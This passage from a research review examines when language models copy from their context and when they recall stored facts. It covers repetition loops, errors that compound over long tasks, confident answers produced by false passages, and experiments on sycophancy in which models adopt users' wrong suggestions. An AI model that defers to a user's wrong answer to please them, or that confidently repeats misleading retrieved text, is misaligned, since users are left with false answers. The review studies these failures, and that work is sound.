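The tuned models resisted a bare false sentence much more often but accepted most coherent passages, as the models of Xie and colleagues did. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) also found that instruction tuning mostly reduced context-following across Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, although Qwen3-8B followed false statements 18.1% more after tuning.

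Differences in tuning data could account for much of this disagreement. Pythia and OLMo were tuned on one public collection, while companies tune their released models on undisclosed mixtures, usually in several stages, some of which may reward correcting a user's mistake. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that three common collections contain few examples whose answers depend on a supplied text, which could teach a model to give less weight to the user's text. The format of the prompt may also matter. The same paper links the resulting loss of context-awareness to the chat template, the markup that separates the user's words from the model's, so a test that leaves out the template could miss the loss. None of the comparisons varied all of these factors, so the cause of the disagreement is still unclear.

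Tuning seems to adjust parts the models already have. Pandere and colleagues found that mostly the same attention heads mattered before and after tuning, and only two or three heads per model family switched from favouring one source to favouring the other. Changing how strongly a model copies or recalls is enough to change its behaviour substantially, so explaining these results doesn't require a new signal of uncertainty.

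Two papers varied the tuning data of larger models. *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025) tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters either in the standard way or with a relevant passage before each response. On questions where the context conflicts with stored knowledge and the context's answer counts as correct, adding the passages raised accuracy from 54.1% to 75.1% for Llama 2, from 60.7% to 72.3% for Llama 3.1 and from 58.2% to 71.0% for Qwen 2.5. The models also gradually lost stored knowledge. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) found a related trade-off in Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The more context they saw during tuning, the better they did with a helpful context, but they generally did worse when the context was missing or contradicted the right answer. Both results would be expected if the training context is nearly always right, because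 copying then nearly always gives the right answer and training gives little practice in recall.

Kim and colleagues tested the effect of unreliable context on their small model. They took a model trained with 1% inconsistency and trained it for 500 more steps on clean documents about 1,000 people. It then relied less on recall when the context conflicted with what it had learned. They also took a model that had seen only consistent documents and trained it further with 1%, 5% or 10% inconsistency. This model came to rely more on recall, especially where it was confident, and the effect was stronger with more inconsistency. A short round of training was enough to change how confidence related to copying.

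No one has repeated this test on a large model. Goyal and colleagues came closest, but they did the opposite, adding passages with false answers to the tuning data and training Llama-2-7B to give those answers. On one collection, this made the model follow altered biographies more often but did not have that effect on the famous sayings. It also lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary reading comprehension from 76% to 62%. So what a model learns about when to trust its context may not carry over from one kind of text to another.

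## Checking for repetition of the model's own text

A model's context includes everything it has written so far, so a model that can't recall an answer can copy from its own text even when the prompt doesn't contain one. Suppose a user asks for 25 films by a director who made ten. Once the model has listed the films it can recall, its own list contains plausible titles, and an induction head can copy them as easily as it copies from a user's document.

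### Finding the source of a repeated answer

Imagine that a user's document names David Nutter as the director of *Supercock*, and that the model gives his name in its first paragraph and again in its third. The second mention could come from the document or from the model's own first paragraph. An experimenter can test this by editing one source at a time:

1. Change the name in the model's first paragraph, leave the document alone, and let the model write the third paragraph again. If the new name appears, the model copied from itself.
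2. Restore the first paragraph and change the name in the document. If the new name appears, the model copied from the document.
3. Remove the name from both places. If the model still gives it, the model may not have copied at all.

The last check is necessary because models often repeat an answer without copying it. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that two independent answers match with probability $\sum_y q(y)^2$, where $q(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$. A model confident enough to give one answer 90% of the time will therefore repeat itself at least 81% of the time, even without copying.

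Models can also make the same mistake twice independently. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer to search a graph with five branches, returning to the start whenever it reached a wrong end. With greedy decoding, in which a model always outputs its most probable token, it kept choosing branches it had already tried. Its first choice was the same on 80% of consecutive visits, which copying could explain. But its second choice was also the same on 60% of them, even though the model never acted on that choice and so had not written it down.

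### Lists with more places than answers

*From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct study of how models respond when they run out of knowledge. The researchers wrote 95 trivia questions with at most 15 answers each and prompted models to list 25 answers to each. One prompt began "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", although the rings have only five. A model that has named all five can stop, change the subject, repeat a colour or invent one.

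Ivgi and colleagues labeled the first appearance of each item as correct or invented, and any later appearance as repeated. They tested Pythia, OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3, mostly with greedy decoding. Weaker models tended to repeat themselves and stronger ones to invent answers. When Pythia-6.9B had been trained on 2 to 4 billion tokens, it mainly repeated itself. With more training, it gave more correct answers and more invented ones. Instruction tuning also shifted models from repetition to invention. Llama 3 70B was an exception, because its tuned version listed fewer items of every kind.

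When the prompt didn't specify a number of answers, larger Pythia models still repeated fewer items than smaller ones (9.7 against 16.4 on average) and invented more (6.2 against 2.9). The request for 25 answers therefore didn't cause this pattern.

Another set of questions had fictional subjects, such as the manga drawn by a nonexistent artist, Haru Tanemura. The models had no stored answers but answered anyway. The share of made-up items in their answers rose from about 15% in Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones, while the share of repeated items fell. Biographies of little-known people showed the same shift.

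These results limit the general claim that models copy when they are uncertain. Models that don't know an answer may also fabricate one, and the stronger models in this study relied more on fabrication. This is consistent with passive competition, because copying has to beat whatever answer the model's weights favour, even if that answer is a guess. A larger model may produce stronger guesses.

The shift to fabrication is also compatible with the finding that strong models accept most false statements in a prompt. Those prompts supplied an answer to the question. In the list experiments, the model could copy only answers it had already given, and a list requires new ones.

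Within a list, Pythia-12B almost always gave correct answers first, then invented ones, then repeats of earlier items. The other models also followed this order far more often than expected by chance. The scoring partly explains this order, since an item has to appear once before the model can repeat it, and the correct answers to a question run out. But a model could start repeating items without inventing any first.

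Models moved into exact repetition gradually, often first producing *degenerate text*, which rephrases earlier statements or follows a pattern with small variations. One model-written biography of the actress Elsa Pataky listed the same shows again in slightly different words, and later repeated whole passages exactly. Ivgi and colleagues measured how repetitive a text was by dividing its number of distinct tokens by its length. Wikipedia articles typically scored 0.7 to 0.8, while biographies by weaker models fell below 0.5 after about 150 tokens.

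Ivgi and colleagues assumed that the models were uncertain without measuring it. They chose tasks that should exhaust a model's knowledge and attributed wrong answers to epistemic uncertainty. That is reasonable for questions about obscure people, but a model that has named all five Olympic colours isn't missing a fact, because its list continues after the correct answers have run out. Repetition at the end of long lists may also be caused by something other than growing uncertainty, since every new line gives the copying heads more text to match.

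When Ivgi and colleagues asked instruction-tuned models to list only facts they were sure of and then stop, nearly all of them went on to invent more. Showing the base versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 examples of lists that ended early worked better. These models then often changed the subject, though the larger ones still invented a larger share of their answers than the smaller ones.

### How a repetition strengthens itself

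Once a model has repeated a sentence, it becomes more likely to repeat it again. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Learning to Break the Loop* by feeding a model the same sentence up to 100 times. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". One earlier copy of the sentence raised the probability of over 90% of its tokens. More copies raised the probabilities further until they levelled off.

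The effect appeared even for strings of random words, but it was stronger for sentences that the model already considered likely, which are the kind that greedy decoding produces. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) found the same rise in eleven newer models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. After 200 repetitions, the median probability of the next repeated token was above 99% in every model.

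Suppose a model listing constellations has just written "Volans" and has a 30% chance of writing it again. If it can predict which constellation comes next, the other 70% might all go to "Vulpecula", so greedy decoding outputs "Vulpecula" and no loop begins. If it can't, the 70% might be spread over fourteen names at 5% each, so greedy decoding outputs "Volans" again. As passive competition predicts, the repeated name is equally probable in both cases and ranks first only when no other name is more probable.

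Pipis and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the training text takes an easy step with probability $p$ and otherwise takes the correct step, which the model can't distinguish from $n-1$ others. The model does best by giving the easy step a probability of $p$ and each of the $n$ other steps $(1-p)/n$. Greedy decoding therefore takes the easy step whenever $n$ is large enough. If the easy step is to restate something, the model can get stuck restating it.

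Now suppose that each further copy of "Volans" adds 1.2 to its logit:

| Copies of "Volans" in the list | Chance of writing it again | Chance of an unbroken run to this point when sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 59% | 18% |
| 3 | 83% | 15% |
| 4 | 94% | 14% |
| 5 | 98% | 13% |

With greedy decoding, the ignorant model never leaves the loop. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so 70% of lists avoid the loop at the first step. But a list that already has three copies has a 76% chance of gaining three more.

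Copying gets stronger in this example only because the copies accumulate, not because of the model's uncertainty about the next constellation. A test for active control therefore has to compare texts with the same number of earlier copies. Otherwise, a researcher could mistake this growth for a response to uncertainty.

Many systems use *top-p sampling*, which keeps only the most probable tokens needed to reach a probability threshold, such as 90%. Once the repeated token reaches the threshold alone, as "Volans" does at four copies, no other token can be sampled. Chen and Wang found that this made it impossible to leave the repetition in 71% to 100% of the repeated passages they tested, depending on the model. Sampling from all tokens always made leaving possible, though the chance could still be tiny.

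A model that leaves a loop still lacks the missing fact. If one of the fourteen names in the example is right, sampling at the first step produces the right name 5% of the time, a wrong name 65% and "Volans" 30%. Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities before sampling. When Ivgi and colleagues did this with Pythia-12B, the model repeated itself less but invented more answers. It also gave fewer correct answers, perhaps because sampling sometimes missed one that the model only narrowly preferred.

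Very little repetition in the training data may be enough to cause this self-reinforcement. Pipis and colleagues added endlessly looping examples to their graph-searching model's training data, at a rate of one in a thousand. The model behaved normally at first, but once it started looping, the probability of continuing rose towards 1. Bayes' rule explains why. In ordinary examples, each trip to the branching point and back had a probability of $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$, while in the looping examples it was certain. After five trips, the odds are about 2.5 to 1 that the example is a looping one, so the best prediction is another loop.

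### Measuring uncertainty around a loop

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, measured entropy instead of assuming uncertainty. They gave Pythia-1.4B the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 sentences and let it continue with greedy decoding. It repeated itself in 82% of cases. For comparison, they put each repeated passage twice into a new prompt to make the model continue the pattern. The loops that arose without such prompting had low entropy from the first repetitions. In the prompted loops, the model's confidence started low and rose sharply around the second repetition.

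Mahaut and Franzon's result seems to contradict the idea that uncertainty starts loops, but their measurement could easily miss that uncertainty. They averaged entropy over every token in repeated passages of about 25 tokens, and most of those tokens are easy to predict once the passage has begun. The uncertainty that matters would occur where the model starts the passage again instead of writing something new. Ivgi and colleagues also note that choosing to repeat may itself raise the logits of the repeated tokens, which would hide any uncertainty that led to the choice.

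Pipis and colleagues tested reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, on problems from a mathematics competition. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13% at the easiest. Most of the other models also looped more on hard problems. In one case, the researchers took the text that OpenThinker3-1.5B had written just before it got stuck and gave it to QwQ-32B, the larger model that had produced its training examples. QwQ-32B continued from the same context without looping, which fits the idea that loops depend on what a model is able to do next. These results are only indirect evidence about uncertainty, because difficulty and model size are proxies for it.

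### Neurons and heads that sustain loops

Researchers have found parts of models that take part in repetition, but not a signal of ignorance that triggers it. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) compared neuron activity before and after a loop began and found some neurons in the middle and last layers whose activity kept growing as the loop continued. According to the survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), these neurons often act after induction heads and amplify their copying signal. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) found features in GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B that caused repetition when activated and reduced it when switched off.

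Comparing activity before and after a loop begins may find the parts of the model that keep it going but miss the ones that started it. The parts involved also differ between loops. In Mahaut and Franzon's experiment, one attention head in Pythia-1.4B strengthened the loops that arose by themselves but weakened the prompted ones, while two other heads contributed to both. Those two became fully active only around the second repetition. Different processes might therefore start a loop, with ordinary copying taking over once there is text to copy.

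### Loops in current models

Newer models still repeat themselves. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, found repetition in Gemma 4 models with up to 31 billion parameters. When they asked the smallest model for all 88 constellations without letting it reason first, it looped in seven of eight attempts. In one list, the first 47 entries were mostly correct, but every entry from number 48 on was Volans. Volans is near the end of the alphabet, so if the list was alphabetical, the model had almost run out of names with 40 places left to fill.

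None of the Gemma 4 models looped when listing the US states or the chemical elements. There are more elements than constellations, so the number of entries alone doesn't explain the loops. Familiarity might, but Lazaridis and colleagues did not measure how well the models knew each list.

They also tried to remove the loops by editing a few of the models' neurons, or groups of neurons in one model. On new random seeds and mostly reworded prompts, the edits reduced the number of loops from 46 to 12 in 384 attempts. In the original tests, editing a single neuron had removed every loop from the smallest model, but in the new tests it only reduced them from six to four. When allowed to write longer answers, the two larger models often corrected themselves endlessly instead of repeating the same text exactly. One repeatedly tried to name an episode of *The Wire*, rejected its answer and started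 again. One would expect this if the edits suppressed repetition without filling the gap in the models' knowledge.

The format of the answer also affects how often models loop. Chen and Wang found that Qwen3-4B looped in 21% of responses to prompts for structured text, such as tables and lists, but never when asked for prose. The rates for Llama-3.1-8B were 16% and 7%. Structured text repeats the same framework on every line, which may trigger copying even when the model has the facts it needs. These experiments on loops used open models with at most about 35 billion parameters, so they don't show how often the strongest models of 2026 loop.

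### Building on earlier errors

Models can also continue their own mistakes in long tasks, even when they have all the information they need. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that matched words to numbers. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

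Accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Each step was scored relative to the previous total, so the models were making new mistakes, not just carrying old ones forward. Larger models handled long histories better, but not the errors in them. Even Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were nearly perfect with a correct history, became less accurate when it contained errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

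This effect is broader than copying, since the wrong answers differed from turn to turn. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, found a more literal case of copying by editing the model's own text, as in the test described above. Qwen3-8B, answering without reasoning first, had to number each record it processed, and it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to the number in one of its earlier answers. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When each later message began with a reminder of the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps. The model therefore copied from its own text even though it was able to count correctly.

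Small models that use software tools can repeat an action that has just failed. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters by adding a failed command and its error message to their records. Gumaan wrote the commands, but the records presented them as the models' own. Among four possible actions, the probability of the failed one rose from 6% before the attempt was added to 54% after.

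To separate copying from the effect of the error message, Gumaan replaced the message with a neutral acknowledgement. The change in the log-probability of the failed command then splits into two parts:

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{error}}}{p_{\text{before}}} = \underbrace{\ln\frac{p_{\text{neutral}}}{p_{\text{before}}}}_{\text{command in the context}} + \underbrace{\ln\frac{p_{\text{error}}}{p_{\text{neutral}}}}_{\text{error message}}$$

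The command's presence accounted for 83% of the effect. But when Gumaan deleted the failed attempt and let the models try again, exact repeats became 2.6 times as common. Deleting the attempt restored the earlier context, so greedy decoding produced the same command again, even though the model had no earlier attempt to copy.

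## Judging when copied answers can be trusted

A copied answer is only as reliable as the text it comes from, so copying helps when that text is right more often than the model would be on its own. In the illustrative example in this table, a search system supplies a passage with every question, and 90% of the passages are right. Without a passage, the model is right on 20% of obscure facts and 97% of famous ones. The last two columns show what happens if someone replaces every passage with a false one.

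| Policy | Obscure facts | Famous facts | Obscure, all passages false | Famous, all passages false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always recall | 20% | 97% | 20% | 97% |
| Always copy | 90% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Copy only when unsure | 90% | 97% | 0% | 97% |

Compared with recall, copying raises accuracy by 70 percentage points on obscure facts and lowers it by 7 on famous ones. A model that copies only when unsure can get the higher accuracy on both. If half the questions are of each kind, it is right 93.5% of the time, against 90% for always copying and 58.5% for always recalling. Copying when unsure is therefore useful, as long as the model's confidence tracks what it knows.

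The same policy leaves the model least protected on the facts it can't check. A disagreement between the passage and the model's own answer can warn that the passage is wrong, but this warning is much stronger for famous facts than for obscure ones. Suppose the passage and the model err independently and never make the same mistake. For famous facts, they disagree on about 13% of questions, and the passage is wrong in 79% of those cases. For obscure facts, they disagree on 82% of questions, and the passage is wrong in only 12% of those cases, hardly more than the 10% of passages that are wrong overall.

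### Confident answers from false passages

Uncertainty is a useful warning before a model reads a passage, but reading can remove it. Suppose a model has no idea who directed *Supercock* and gives ten names a probability of 10% each. For *The Dark Knight*, "Christopher Nolan" leads "David Nutter" by 6 logits, and those are the only two candidates. A passage then names David Nutter as the director of both films, which adds 5 to the logit of his name. The entropies, again with invented numbers, are:

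| Film | Before the passage | After the passage | Most probable answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Dark Knight* | 0.02 bits | 0.84 bits | Christopher Nolan (73%) |
| *Supercock* | 3.32 bits | 0.50 bits | David Nutter (94%) |

After reading the passage, the model is more certain about the film it has learned nothing about. The entropy for *Supercock* would also be 0.50 bits if the passage had named the right director, provided his name was among the ten. Low entropy after reading therefore shows that the passage determined the answer, not that the model had learned the director's name.

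Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, looked for this effect in Fanar1-9b, Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They sampled 15 answers to each question with no context, with a correct passage and with a passage that GPT-4.1 mini had rewritten to mislead. They classed a question as mostly right if more than 60% of the answers were correct, and as mostly wrong if fewer than 40% were. Correct passages raised the number of correct answers to nearly 15 for many questions, and misleading passages lowered it to nearly zero for many.

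On questions that went from mostly right to mostly wrong, all three models' uncertainty scores tended to become lower or more tightly clustered, most of all in Gemma3-12B. The scores should have risen if the models had detected the conflict. A fourth model, gpt-oss-20B, stayed about as uncertain when misled as it was before. That is better calibrated, but an unchanged score still gives no warning that the model has been misled.

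Two details of the design limit what this shows. The score for epistemic uncertainty is

$$\text{EU} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k + 1)}$$

where $a_1$ to $a_K$ are the $K$ highest logits. It falls when all the logits rise together, although this leaves the probabilities unchanged. With $K = 10$, raising every logit from 19 to 24 lowers the score from 0.05 to 0.04. A lower score therefore doesn't have to mean lower entropy. Also, the prompt told the models to answer only from the sources provided. A model that repeated the false passage was following instructions, so its confidence may partly reflect that it had done what the prompt asked.

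Zhou and colleagues also tried to detect wrong answers with linear probes on the models' activations. On TriviaQA, the best probe for each model had an AUC of 0.78 to 0.82, and the average log-probability of the answer's tokens did nearly as well, at 0.77 to 0.81. Probes had a clearer advantage on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, with AUCs of 0.73 to 0.79 compared with 0.60 to 0.64 for each model's best uncertainty score. But the researchers present these tests as a study of models relying on their own parameters. They report no separate score for answers that a misleading passage had turned wrong, and the probes might fail on those errors.

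*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested this more directly by measuring the probability that Qwen2.5-7B gave to its own answer being true. When a user's false suggestion had changed the model's answer from right to wrong, this probability fell by 0.85 on average. Asking a model to judge its answer might therefore catch some copied errors. However, the model had first answered these questions correctly, so it had a stored answer to judge against. It would have much less to judge against for a fact it never learned.

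### Tasks that need the passage, stored knowledge or both

Whether copying is an error also depends on the task. *Task Matters* used questions with two documented answers, such as what most residents of the village of Kodimunai do for a living. One source lists fishing, and another lists a mixture of IT, medicine, engineering and trade. The study first established which answer each model gave on its own, then supplied one of three kinds of passage: one that agreed with the model, a plausible one that supported the other answer, or an implausible one written by an LLM, such as a passage attributing the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a dance party.

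The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's scores on five tasks. The second and third rows are accuracies, and the others are F1 scores, which give partial credit.

| Task | Passage agrees | Plausible conflict | Implausible conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy out the sentence with the answer | 75.1 | 71.4 | 80.4 |
| Answer only from the passage | 78.8 | 47.2 | 42.6 |
| Answer only from stored knowledge | 82.8 | 48.5 | 62.5 |
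| Combine the passage with stored knowledge | 84.4 | 61.5 | 69.0 |
| Combine two passages, one on each side | 82.3 | 60.2 | 67.1 |

Conflict between the passage and the model's stored knowledge made little difference when the model only had to copy a sentence. It lowered the score in every other task, including the two in which the prompt specified whether to use the passage or stored knowledge. So the model still used the source it should have ignored in those two tasks.

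GPT-5.2 had the same difficulty. On questions it had to answer from stored knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible conflict and 71.8% with an implausible one. When it had to rely on the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with an implausible conflict than with an agreeing passage. A stronger model can therefore still follow the passage when it should use stored knowledge, and use stored knowledge when it should follow the passage. Not all of these drops are factual errors, because both answers had support in real sources. The stored-knowledge task counted an answer as right only if it matched the model's earlier answer, so a model that changed its answer after reading a good passage was marked wrong.

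When the plausible passage gave reasons for its conflicting answer, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 85.5% on questions about the passage and fell from 25.7% to 4.1% on questions about stored knowledge. Repeating the passage until it was as long as the version with reasons also improved answers about the passage, but it reduced recall of stored knowledge less.

The failure is more serious than the F1 scores in the last two rows suggest. When there is a conflict, the right response is to give both answers. A model that gives only one of them has perfect precision and 50% recall, for an F1 of 67, so we would expect scores near 60 from a model that nearly always gives one answer. The exact-match rates confirm this. With a plausible conflict, Qwen2.5-7B gave exactly the two right answers 0.5% of the time when it had one passage and 1.3% of the time when it had both. A user would see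 a single answer and no sign that the sources disagree.

Strong knowledge did not prevent the drops. They also occurred on questions that the models had answered correctly with the agreeing passage. (The published figures for this check seem to be running averages across the columns, which makes the drops look smaller. Undoing the averaging changes Qwen2.5-7B's 75.6% on stored-knowledge questions with a plausible conflict to about 51%.)

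The same conflict affects models that grade other models' answers. A grader should compare an answer with the reference answer it receives, even if it would answer differently. One question was whether you can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was yes. The graded response also said yes, but it repeated the passage's advice to use sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. On 50 examples, Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce) was 0.79 between GPT-4o and human annotators and 0.90 between the humans. A grader with this bias would also distort research on copying, because it would count some faithfully copied answers as failures to copy.

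### Whether doubt makes models yield to users

When a user insists on a wrong answer, that answer becomes part of the context. A model that adopts it may be copying because it lacks knowledge. It may also be deferring to please the user, a tendency called *sycophancy* that researchers often attribute to training on human approval. If uncertainty contributes to the switch, models should give up their first answer more often when they were less sure of it.

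Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tested this on seven models with multiple-choice questions. They sampled 100 answers to each question (50 for GPT-5.4) and called the model certain if all the answers were the same. After the model chose an answer, they suggested a different option that was always wrong. The table shows how often the models switched to that option when they were certain and when they were uncertain.

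| Subject | Average of seven models | GPT-5.4 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% → 39.6% | 16.6% → 18.1% | 24.9% → 48.2% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% → 35.1% | 9.8% → 16.3% | 24.3% → 54.5% |
| Economics | 10.1% → 37.6% | 5.5% → 21.9% | 7.0% → 77.2% |
| Business | 16.2% → 29.9% | 13.9% → 29.9% | 10.0% → 53.6% |

Models yielded more when they were uncertain in almost every case. The exceptions were a few models whose rates barely changed, such as Granite 4.1 30B on diagnosis (25.2% and 25.4%). But the largest effects come from small numbers of questions. Llama's overall switch rate in economics was 9.9%, which means it was uncertain on only about 4% of the questions, or roughly 35 of 844. About two thirds of its switches came from questions on which it was certain. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) similarly found that pressure had an effect several times larger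 on questions where a model was close to undecided, but that questions the model answered with certainty accounted for about half of the total effect in the most affected models.

Guo and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish that switching under certainty is "pure sycophancy", as they call it. In the main tests the suggestion was neutral ("Consider this alternative option"), so the user had expressed no opinion to agree with. Also, 100 identical answers don't show complete certainty, because the chance of a different answer could still be as high as 3%. At 3%, the model's answer leads by about 3.5 logits, and a copying term of 4 would overturn it without any tendency to please. Switching increased when the suggestion was presented as the user's belief or came from an expert such as an attending physician, so who endorses an answer also matters.

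*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) also reports that models yield more when their original answer was wrong, and attributes this to low confidence. But a wrong answer is only a rough proxy for low confidence. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured confidence more precisely in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, hid its choice from it, and then told it that another language model with a stated accuracy had chosen the other option. At each stated accuracy, the model usually switched if its initial confidence was below a certain level and usually didn't if it was above. The table gives that level, its log-odds, and the log-odds at which a Bayesian reasoner would switch.

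| Stated accuracy of the advice | Confidence at the threshold | In log-odds | Bayesian threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.77 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.92 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| 70% | 0.96 | 3.2 | 0.8 |

Advice that is right half the time on a two-way choice carries no information, yet Gemma usually followed it when its own confidence was below 0.77. This threshold rose with the stated accuracy of the advice, as it should, but was always too high. Gemma's choices therefore depended on both its own confidence and the source's reliability, but it gave contrary advice too much weight. Averaged over all accuracies, its confidence moved 2.6 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule after contrary advice, and 1.1 times as far after supporting advice.

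A fixed copying term would produce a sharp threshold. With such a term, a model can yield to a user's claim less often without giving the claim any less weight. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) makes this point about released models, whose probabilities are sharper than those of the base models they came from. Their answers have a larger lead, so the same copying term changes fewer of them.

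### Lack of knowledge or a tendency to please

Experimenters can distinguish between the two explanations by changing who makes the claim, who sees the answer, and whether the user offers an answer.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) varied the first two. They gave two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) questions the models could answer correctly, and added an endorsement of a plausible wrong option. The models followed the endorsement far more often when it came from a credible source, such as an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool, than when it came from the user. They followed the user somewhat more often than they followed a neutral third party. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer more often chose the one backed by the source.

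The user's false claim moved the model's answers by similar amounts whether or not the user would see them. In one condition, the prompt said that the user would read the answer and could reply. In the other, it said that only a private grader would read it. The result counts against the idea that models agree only to win approval in the moment. It is weaker evidence against a habit of agreeing learned from training on human approval, because such a habit might operate whoever is reading. Both prompts also said that the model's score depended only on factual correctness, which could have reduced any tendency to please.

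Yielding to users and accepting claims from credible sources also depend on some of the same weights. In each of two open models, Shapira and colleagues set to zero 1,000 weights that supported yielding to users. The models then also accepted fewer claims from credible sources, including true ones that would have corrected a mistake, though their general abilities were largely unchanged. When the researchers selected weights again using only examples with credible sources, about a third of the 1,000 were the same. Repeating the original selection with new examples gave 70% to 85% overlap, so some of the weights that support yielding to users may not affect how the models respond to credible sources.

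Tran varied the user's follow-up message, which just repeated the question, agreed with the model, called its answer wrong, or supplied another answer. Models rarely corrected a mistake unless the message contained the right answer. Qwen2.5-7B made 81 errors that persisted after the user repeated the question once. Repeating it several more times corrected two of them, and starting a new conversation corrected none. Supplying the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. Supplying a plausible wrong answer turned many right answers wrong in the same way. Copying therefore accounts for both the errors users introduce and nearly all the corrections they achieve.

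Copying can't explain everything, however. The models also abandoned some correct answers when told only "I think that's wrong", which contains no new answer to copy. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* reports that ranking models by how far they yield to an opposing opinion gives an order almost unrelated to their ranking under a bare challenge. The two kinds of pressure therefore probably work in different ways, and a single rate of "sycophancy" mixes them.

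A model that rarely adopts suggested answers is harder to mislead, but it can also be harder to correct. In a test where the suggested answer was right half the time, Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer in 21% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 78%. When the same suggestion came from a credible source, Opus 5 adopted it in only 27% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 98%. The experiment did not measure each model's initial confidence, so Opus 5 may have adopted fewer suggestions because it favored its own answers more strongly.

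### From artificial conflicts to real documents

Most of the evidence on copying comes from passages that researchers altered or wrote to contradict the model. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that such passages differ from those that search systems find. They built a dataset, DRUID, from 1,329 claims that professional fact-checkers had assessed, with up to five pieces of evidence for each, mostly from web searches. Annotators judged whether each piece supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient.

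About half of the retrieved texts in DRUID had no clear stance or too little information to decide, a case that artificial datasets leave out. Conflicts were also less frequent than in artificial datasets. Llama 3.1 8B disagreed with 97% of the supporting passages in CounterFact, a collection of one-sentence falsehoods, and with 71% of the refuting passages in ConflictQA, from Xie and colleagues. In DRUID it disagreed with 58% of the supporting passages. Even that figure may be high for ordinary use, since fact-checkers tend to choose doubtful claims.

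To compare how much the models used each text, Hagström and colleagues measured how far the probabilities of "True", "False" and "None" moved in the direction the text supports. They divided each change by the largest change possible:

$$\Delta P = \begin{cases} \dfrac{P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}}{1 - P_{\text{before}}} & \text{if the probability rose} \\[2ex] \dfrac{P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}}{P_{\text{before}}} & \text{if it fell} \end{cases}$$

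This score avoids the problem with the persuasion score in *DYNAMICQA*, which was higher for models that had further to move. On this score, a model that goes from 5% to 95% gets 0.95, and one that goes from 50% to 95% gets 0.90.

With the artificial datasets, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia-6.9B used supporting passages heavily and often moved away from what refuting passages stated. With real documents, supporting evidence had less effect and the models rarely moved away from refuting evidence. So artificial passages exaggerate both the influence of context and some of the models' resistance to it. No single property of a text, such as its length or its similarity to the claim, predicted its influence well. When refuting a claim, texts from fact-checking sites had more influence than others, perhaps because they address the claim directly and assertively.

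A longer prompt could also reduce copying. In *Harnessing the Unseen*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2025) took a passage that contradicted the model's knowledge and hid it in increasing amounts of irrelevant text. As the context grew, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B more often gave their stored answer instead of the one in the passage. Tests that place a false sentence directly before the question may therefore overstate how often these models would copy it from a long document.

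Real documents can also mislead a model without stating anything false. Tran used a keyword search to find one sentence for each TriviaQA question. Sentences that contained the right answer corrected 67% to 76% of persistent errors, while the others corrected at most 16% and, in the worst case, turned 70% of correct answers wrong. If half of what a search returns is insufficient to answer the question, this kind of harm could be more common than the direct contradictions that most experiments study.

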